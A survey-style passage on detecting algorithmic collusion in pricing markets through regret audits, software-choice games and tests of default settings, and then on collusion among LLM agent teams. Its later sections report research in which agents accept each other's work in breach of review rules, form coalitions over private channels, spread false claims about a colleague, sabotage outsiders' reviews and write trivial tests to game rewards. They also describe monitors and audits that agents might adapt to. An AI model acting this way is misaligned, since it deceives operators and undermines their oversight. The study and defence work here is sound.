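A regulator usually can't copy a market or retrain its sellers, but it may be able to demand a seller's records. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose treating a seller as non-collusive if it came close to making its best response to the market it faced. They measure this with *calibrated regret*, another name for swap regret. For each price p that the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement price q that would have earned the most in those same rounds. Adding up the gains and dividing by the number of rounds T gives

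regret = (1/T) × Σₚ max over q of Σₜ [(q − c) xₜ(q) − (p − c) xₜ(p)],

where c is the seller's cost, xₜ(q) is what it would have sold at price q in round t, and the inner sum covers the rounds in which it charged p.

In this example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys whichever offers the better deal, if either is worth its price. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers charge 0.60 and 0.65. The table shows the first seller's options while its rival stays at 0.65.

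| Price | Share of buyers | Profit at a cost of 0.10 | Profit at a cost of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.176 | 0.110 |
| 0.55 | 0.389 | 0.175 | 0.117 |
| 0.60 (charged) | 0.339 | 0.169 | 0.119 |
| 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.159 | 0.116 |

At its true cost, the seller's regret is about 0.006 per round, because it would have earned that much more by charging 0.50. If the auditor believes the cost is 0.25, it will calculate that 0.60 is the best price and that regret is zero.

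The auditor needs the price and sales in each round, and the probabilities with which the software chose among prices, but not the rivals' records or the software's code. The auditor has to estimate sales at the prices the seller didn't charge. Suppose the software picks a particular price 10 percent of the time and sells to 40 percent of buyers at that price. The auditor counts sales of 0.4/0.1 = 4 in the rounds with that price and zero in the others, which averages out to the correct 0.4.

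This method works only if the software occasionally tries every price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement. If a price was outside the software's range in some round, the auditor assumes that sales would have matched those at the nearest lower price within the range. This is the highest figure that the records allow, so missing information counts against the seller.

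They tested the audit on memoryless Q-learners in the market above, which mostly ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65. With exploration included, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. A seller passes if its estimated regret is below a threshold for at least one cost the regulator considers plausible. With a threshold of 0.006, this seller would fail if the regulator knew its true cost but pass if the regulator thought 0.30 was plausible.

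The audit also needs a lot of data. With 19 prices, a target regret of 0.006 and each price charged at least 1 percent of the time, the formula requires about 1.8 trillion rounds for 95 percent confidence. That number covers the worst case, and smaller samples can still be informative, but the audit is realistic only for markets with very frequent sales.

A test based on ordinary regret, which compares the seller's earnings only with those from fixed prices, would be too lenient. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that can recognise buyers with low values for both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn more, so ordinary regret is not positive. Calibrated regret is positive because the seller would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66.

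If every seller's regret is low at its true cost, the market is close to an equilibrium in which no seller gains by changing how it prices in a single round. A pass by one seller is much weaker evidence. In the model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the seller with no swap regret would pass even though the market price is high, and only an audit of its rival would reveal the problem. A pass also covers only what the software did during the audited period.

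Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either, because the software may optimise badly or, like the advertising bidders, maximise something other than profit. But for an operator that wants low prices, the audit has an advantage over tests for punishment because it can also detect spontaneous coupling.

### When owners choose the software

Most experiments give every participant the same algorithm with the same settings. Real owners choose their software and will replace a program that rivals exploit, so high prices between identical learners may depend on choices that no sensible owner would make. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, study the choice of software as a separate game.

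The researchers first trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. They sorted the strategies by how well each did with its training partner and against a rival that exploited it as fully as possible. An owner could then choose a type of strategy and a learning rate for further learning, or a program that started from random estimates, which gave ten options. The researchers paired sellers from different training runs for 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They used the profits to work out which choices were equilibria, meaning that neither owner would gain by picking a different option.

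With equal costs of 1, collusion survived. In one equilibrium, both owners chose strategies that had colluded well in training but were easy to exploit, and let them keep learning quickly, which gave a collusion index of about 0.7. In another, owners chose at random among three options and the index was about 0.5. Pairs that had trained together scored above 0.8 with little further learning, so testing only such pairs overstates the risk. Further learning restored much of the collusion between agents that had not trained together, so testing them with learning turned off can understate it.

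Unequal costs changed the result more. When one seller's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the lower-cost seller mostly chose a competitive strategy that learned slowly, and collusion didn't last. Calvano and colleagues found an index of about 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but their sellers used identical settings. Collusion also weakened when owners could choose programs that started with pessimistic estimates of future profit.

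How much sellers collude also depends on their learning algorithm. Sellers using upper confidence bound (UCB) learning, a relative of LinUCB, colluded more with each other than Q-learners did. But the most profitable response to most of these UCB sellers was a Q-learner that started from random estimates, so an owner might not keep using UCB.

Luo and colleagues ran a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, using four prices, 50 rounds and six combinations of instructions and history. Two combinations were equilibria, and both brought profits close to the level expected under full collusion. Without history, the agents usually priced competitively. A test that starts every language-model agent with an empty history could therefore miss collusion that appears once the agents have records to read.

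These equilibria depend on the available options, and the analysis assumes that owners know each other's costs. The results are more useful for ruling out implausible combinations than for predicting what firms will buy.

### Default settings

Many online sellers set up their pricing software by choosing simple rules on a form, such as "match the lowest price". Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the design of these forms affects prices in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*. They analysed data from 966 participants, who played in fixed pairs. Each participant built a pricing rule that competed against their partner's for 50 rounds per game, and could revise it between games. Prices ran from 2, the competitive price, to 10. Costs were zero, and the cheaper seller got the sale.

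All participants could build the same rules. The treatments changed only the advice and shortcuts on the form.

| Form | Average price | Tit-for-tat rules |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.43 | 8% |
| Neutral chatbot adviser | 3.52 | 7% |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12% |
| Warning and chatbot promoting higher profits | 4.15 | 7% |
| Warning and menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 23% |
| Warning and one-click tit-for-tat | 5.28 | 40% |

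The tit-for-tat rules broadly match the rival's price after a lost sale. The one-click version came with a recommended starting price of 10, and higher starting prices explained much of the difference between treatments. The neutral chatbot had no significant effect.

To test whether both sellers had to see the same advice, Hillenbrand and colleagues replayed the rules from the first game against opponents who had used the basic form. The warning alone still raised the average price from 3.23 by 0.33, and the one-click option raised it by 0.63. So part of the effect remains when only one seller's tool encourages high prices, though the effect is larger when both sellers' tools do.

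Although the participants were not professional sellers, the experiment gives an operator good reason to test the defaults and advice that vendors provide, as well as the rules their software allows. The same applies when firms let a language model fill in the form. In 15 pairs where both models used extended reasoning, the average price was 5.20, about as high as with the one-click option.

### Reading agents' reasoning

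Language-model agents write out reasons for their prices, and reading those reasons seems to offer a way to skip all these tests. *Faithful yet Collusive* compared what nine models wrote with how they priced in markets of two and three sellers. One measure compared the causes an agent gave for its prices with the relationships in the market data. Another compared the agent's stated attitude, competitive or cooperative, with its pricing.

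Neither measure tracked collusion reliably. With two sellers, GPT-5 had a collusion index of 0.56 and gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices, scoring 0.94 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded more, with an index of 0.98, and its account scored only 0.68, but it wrote openly about cooperating. Checking for false explanations would have missed GPT-5's collusion, though checking for cooperative language could have caught Claude's.

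These results support the paper's warning against relying on written reasoning, but they don't show that monitoring is useless. The researchers measured whether the reasoning was accurate, not how often a monitor reading it would correctly identify collusion. Their measure of attitude was also crude. They counted a price above the rival's last price as cooperative and a similar price as neutral, so two sellers both holding the monopoly price would be counted as neutral.

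Written reasoning can also raise false alarms. In Tran and Yu's tests, open models that never retaliated still mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses, compared with 46 percent for GPT-5.2. An operator can use written reasoning to decide which deviations to test, but shouldn't treat it as conclusive.

### A test plan

An operator with a simulator of its market could combine these methods as follows. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards, and the operator should settle on final values before the first run.

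1. Compute the competitive and monopoly outcomes for each set of costs, objectives and participants, using only the prices or bids that the rules allow.
2. Choose the learners. A pricing test should include Q-learners with and without memory, a neural-network method such as soft actor-critic, a no-swap-regret learner, language-model agents from at least two developers, and the default rules of popular tools. An auction test should add budget-pacing programs and bidders that maximise return on investment.
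3. Add controls. One pair should follow written rules for colluding and punishing, and another should consider only the current round. If the test misses punishment in the first pair or reports it in the second, the operator should fix the test before going further.
4. Run each condition 300 times with cheap programs and 60 times with language-model agents. If a problem occurs in 1 percent of markets, 300 runs have a 95 percent chance of including it. Sixty runs give the same chance of finding a problem that occurs in 5 percent. A whole market counts as one run, however many rounds it lasts.
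5. Test learners with their training partners, with partners from other runs and with different kinds of software. Let new pairs keep learning for as long as they would meet in practice.
6. Repeat the tests with and without the design feature. Vary the number of participants, cost differences, price steps, prompt wording, past history and currency unit, using a factorial design to keep the number of combinations manageable.
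7. Tabulate what each program earns against every other, and find which choices of software are equilibria for the owners.

Testers should measure failure by the loss to the party the environment serves, because erratic sellers can hurt customers without making high profits. A loss of 0 represents the competitive outcome and 1 represents monopoly. The environment fails if, in any equilibrium from step 7 or with any common default, the average loss is significantly above 0.1 or more than 5 percent of runs end with a loss above 0.3. It fails even if no one is punishing price cuts.

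The cause matters afterwards, when the operator chooses a remedy. Forced deviations and regret can narrow it down.

| Finding | Likely cause | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' responses make even the best long deviation unprofitable | Punishment, or a rival that learns to follow price cuts | What participants see of each other, or what a price-cutter gets to keep |
| Regret is high and a lasting deviation would pay | Coupling or another learning failure | Feedback about other actions, or the timing of updates |
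| Regret is low and nobody punishes | Market power, or a wrong benchmark | Capacity, entry or the payment rule |

The operator should rerun the failed conditions after each change and repeat the whole plan when a widely used model or a vendor's default settings change.

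## Applying the findings to groups of AI agents outside markets

A test for collusion in a market compares the outcome with what competition would produce. Agents that write software or schedule patients together have no competitive price to use as a comparison. The operator who assigned the work wants them to cooperate on most things, so the natural benchmark is what they would do if each followed the operator's instructions. Collusion is then a joint departure from those instructions that benefits the agents and harms the operator.

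The usual remedies for collusion also interfere more with legitimate work outside markets. An auctioneer can forbid bidders to talk without hurting the honest ones, but agents building a program together need to tell each other about interfaces and faults.

### Agents that check each other's work

In *Sticky Collusion*, Joshua Cahyono gave pairs of language-model agents a condition for accepting each other's work that they could never meet. In each episode, each agent tested a Python function against its specification and recorded whether it had a bug. The agents then sent each other two messages of up to 200 characters as evidence, and each accepted or rejected the other's work. An agent was allowed to accept only if it had received its partner's complete log. The logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and never fit in the messages, so the rule always required rejection. But an agent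 earned 10 points when its verdict matched the true quality of its partner's work, and accepting usually earned more than rejecting.

Agents start by rejecting each other's summaries, but many pairs come to accept them. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. He saved each pair's history at its second collusive episode, then resumed copies of that history with one thing changed. He used 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes that were collusive.

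| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
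| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. The reward therefore started the behavior, and the agents' memory kept it going.

With the reward stopped, replacing one agent cut collusion to zero, but only because both agents had to accept and the newcomer never did so without the log. The agent that stayed still accepted in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts for the three models. With the reward running, newcomers learned to accept too, and collusion formed again within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model. An outsider can hold prices down in a mixed market if it keeps competing, but these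 newcomers learned from the same reward as the other agents.

Wiping both memories ended collusion in every history, but deleting only part of them often did not. Deleting only past messages stopped GPT-6-Luna from colluding and cut Gemini's collusion rate to 45 percent, but DeepSeek's stayed at 100 percent.

Repairing the channel worked without wiping the agents' memories. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit and planted faults in one agent's work. Partners with a history of collusion accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

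This is probably not collusion in the sense used for markets. An agent gets its points for a correct verdict whatever its partner decides, so it would gain from accepting even if its partner always rejected. Each agent seems to have learned separately that a summary is good enough. That would explain why the habit persisted after a change of partner, whereas coordination between Q-learning sellers mostly doesn't. The penalty had little effect because it only cancelled the 10 points for a correct acceptance, so an agent gained nothing by rejecting its partner's sound work.

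Whether collusion persists may also depend on the task. In a small test with database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after a notice that the reward had stopped.

### Private channels in cooperative teams

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for coalitions inside teams whose members should all serve one goal. The agents assign software tickets, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies around hospitals. Each task has a formula for the team's total reward and for each agent's share, so the researchers can calculate each agent's regret.

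The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of agents outside the suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside. If outsiders could each have gained 5 more and coalition members only 2 more, the advantage is 3. A positive number means coalition members came closer, on average, to their best options than the others did.

The researchers tested whether agents would collude without being prompted to. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described it neutrally and changed nothing else. They tested 19 models, and another language model scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. The score rose by 0.51 on average (95 percent interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, and it increased in only 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce.

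The private channel therefore changed what agents wrote more reliably than it changed what they did. A longer test of GPT-4.1 mini found a significant gain for the pair, but the researchers had picked that model because its effect had looked large.

The change in writing is also hard to interpret. In one private message from these tests, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work, which would be good teamwork on a public channel. The private channel also gives the pair more room to plan, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

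The harm a coalition can do depends on its members' roles. Nakamura and colleagues instructed coalitions of agents to damage the hospitals' results. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies raised the team's normalised regret from below 0.10 to between 0.16 and 0.30, while coalitions of ordinary departments generally did less damage. An operator that can check only some agents should start with those that control shared resources.

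### Failures without collusion

A team can also fail its operator when no agent gains from the failure. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars and discharging one costs 500. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, the program has to treat at least 27, which costs

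(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = 1,445 dollars per patient.

The agents can't meet both targets, so the experiment measures which one they sacrifice.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders that all used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave on a task from its model's general ability or from the team's behavior on one other task.

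Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice missed cases, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average sepsis gap, but only 16 percent of the gap in the news task, where the effect wasn't significant. The researchers observed the behaviors rather than assigning them, so neither figure is a causal estimate.

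Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the prompt told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. With this remedy, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 32 percentage points across the five Claude models tested.

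Measures against collusion could make this kind of failure worse. A group chat raised the sepsis score by 54 points with Mythos Preview, although it didn't help Opus 4.6. An operator that banned such chats to prevent collusion would lose that benefit. Before restricting communication, the operator should give the whole job to one agent. If that agent breaks the same rule, the problem is probably the rule or the reward. If it does well and the team doesn't, the operator can test whether closing private channels or making one agent responsible for the result brings the team up to the single agent's level.

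### Human remedies and their four difficulties

Idowu and colleagues sort human measures against collusion into five groups and propose a counterpart to each for AI systems.

| Human measure | Counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion from the system |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report, rewards for agents that detect collusion |
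| Monitoring and auditing | Logs of messages, actions and memory, with random audits |
| Market design | Limits on what agents see and whom they meet, and a mix of models |
| Governance | Independent oversight, staged deployment, a human able to stop the system |

The paper describes its mapping as conceptual, and earlier evidence complicates parts of it. For example, the paper suggests delaying or aggregating feedback, but simple learners sometimes need detailed feedback to compete. It also recommends mixing models, which had no consistent effect in Lee's pricing experiment.

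They describe four difficulties that human cartels pose less sharply, and these matter to different degrees when one operator runs all the agents.

Tracing a coordinated outcome to a particular agent, training run or developer is difficult, but an operator that can copy and rerun its system can partly solve this problem. Cahyono replaced one agent at a time and found that the habit stayed with the agent that kept its memory, without examining the model's internal workings. This method doesn't settle who should pay for any damage, but the operator can repair the environment without knowing that.

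Copied or altered identities are a serious problem on an open platform, where owners can relaunch sanctioned agents. An operator that controls every agent's name and memory can instead benefit from easy copying by replacing a compromised agent with a fresh one. In Cahyono's experiment, replacements with the same model and name as their predecessors began by rejecting. A useful identity record therefore has to include which memory an agent carries.

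Telling harmful coordination from useful cooperation is probably the hardest of the four. Nakamura and colleagues could measure the difference in actions because they had a formula for the team's reward. Most real work has no such formula, but the operator can create a benchmark for a small sample by planting faults that it knows the right response to.

Finally, agents may adapt to whatever a detector looks for, especially when its results feed into their training or memory. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits to make scrutiny less predictable. Repairing an impossible rule avoids much of the problem because the repair does not depend on detection.

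### A pool of coding agents

Suppose an operator runs 200 agents that write changes to a large program and review one another's changes over thousands of rounds. Reviewers might start approving changes without checking them, either for certain partners or for everyone. The operator should first make sure that reviewers can obtain all the evidence the operator's rules require, the repair that worked in Cahyono's experiment. It could then start with these settings.

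| Feature | Setting | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Software picks two reviewers at random | Direct evidence, from simulated peer review |
| Memory | Reviewers start each review without a record of earlier ones | Direct evidence for full wipes |
| Identity | Agents don't see names, but the operator's logs do | Analogy from markets |
| Feedback | Hidden tests cover both approved and rejected changes | Analogy from markets |
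| Outside checkers | One agent answers for the whole program, and the operator plants some faults | Direct evidence for the first part, conjecture for the second |
| Rewards | Finding a real fault pays more than approving sound code | Conjecture, with some evidence from training |

The case for random pairing comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, who simulated peer review at AI conferences. If a writer has m allies among the A − 1 other agents and software draws R reviewers at random, the expected number of allies among the reviewers is

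E = Rm/(A − 1).

When reviewers are assigned at random, the chance that an agent draws at least one ally can't be higher than the expected number of allies among its reviewers. With four allies and two reviewers, the chance is about 4 percent in a pool of 200 and 39 percent in a pool of 20. If allies can ask to review each other's work and each request succeeds 30 percent of the time, the chance is at least 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, however large the pool is. Random pairing protects against a small ring, but not against a reviewer that has learned to approve everyone's work.

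*The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may have the same blind spots. But a different model isn't always a better reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested pairings on 116 programming problems, with reviewers that could read and rewrite the code but not run it. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6 to 89.7 percent, and GPT-5.5 raised it to 84.5 percent by reviewing its own work. But GPT-5.5 lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4 to 82.8 percent. The operator should measure each pairing of writer and reviewer before using it.

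Wiping a reviewer's memory also removes what it has learned about the program. The operator could keep a separate technical record of specifications and test results, without past verdicts or messages between agents. It is unclear whether that would be safe, since partial deletion often failed. The operator also has to repeat the wipe before every review, because fresh DeepSeek pairs in *Sticky Collusion* started colluding within five episodes in all 15 runs while the reward continued.

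Hiding names makes it harder for auction bidders to favour allies or punish cheats, and the same should hold for reviewers. But hiding names would do little to stop agents that habitually skip checks, whoever their partner is. In Cahyono's experiment, GPT-6-Luna agents accepted a replacement partner's work 73 percent of the time after the reward stopped, whether or not he told them about the replacement. Dividing the pool into competing teams may encourage sabotage. Li and colleagues ran conferences of language-model agents in which DeepSeek ring members sabotaged outsiders' papers in 75 percent of opportunities, compared with 12 percent for reviewers outside the rings. When the researchers told members to count only their own papers, the rate was still 39 percent.

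An operator usually finds out when reviewers approve a faulty change, because the program breaks, but not when they reject a sound one. Running hidden tests on both approved and rejected changes would supply the missing information, much as counterfactual feedback does for bidders. Reviewers that keep no memory between reviews can't learn from these results, so the operator should use them to select or retrain reviewers. The operator should also record whether reviewers followed the review procedure, because rewarding only correct verdicts can teach them to skip it.

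The agent that answers for the whole program needs permission to change any part of it, as in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, and should work from a test record that no agent can edit. Nakamura and colleagues' meeting task provides related evidence for such records. Some agents in the task spread false claims about a colleague's availability. Acceptance of these claims fell from 8 of 40 cases to none when all agents could see the colleague's true schedule. The same researchers also tested a monitor for private messages between agents, which posted suspicious exchanges on the public channel. Among agents instructed to favour their own coalition, the monitor cut the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

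Rewards can make reviewers careless even if no two agents cooperate. Suppose one change in ten is faulty, a correct verdict earns 10 points, and a proper check always finds the fault but uses 2 points' worth of computing time. Approving everything earns 9 points on average, while checking earns 8. If catching a fault pays 40 points instead, checking earns

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 11.

Planting faults has a similar effect. If 30 percent of changes are faulty and every correct verdict earns 10 points, an agent that approves everything averages 7 points per change, while one that checks still earns 8. A written instruction to check carefully may achieve much less, since a written ban on collusion did little in a market experiment where enforced rules worked.

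The operator should not reward agents for agreeing with each other. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports that cooperating coding agents can optimise for agreement instead of correctness. Training one model to write both code and the tests for it is also risky. According to *Code-A1* (2026), such a model can learn to write trivial tests, because the reward for passing them offsets the penalty for weak testing. The paper proposes training two models with opposing rewards, one for writing code that passes the tests and the other for writing tests that the code fails. The operator would still have to check that the tests are valid, or the second model could earn rewards for tests that no correct program would pass.
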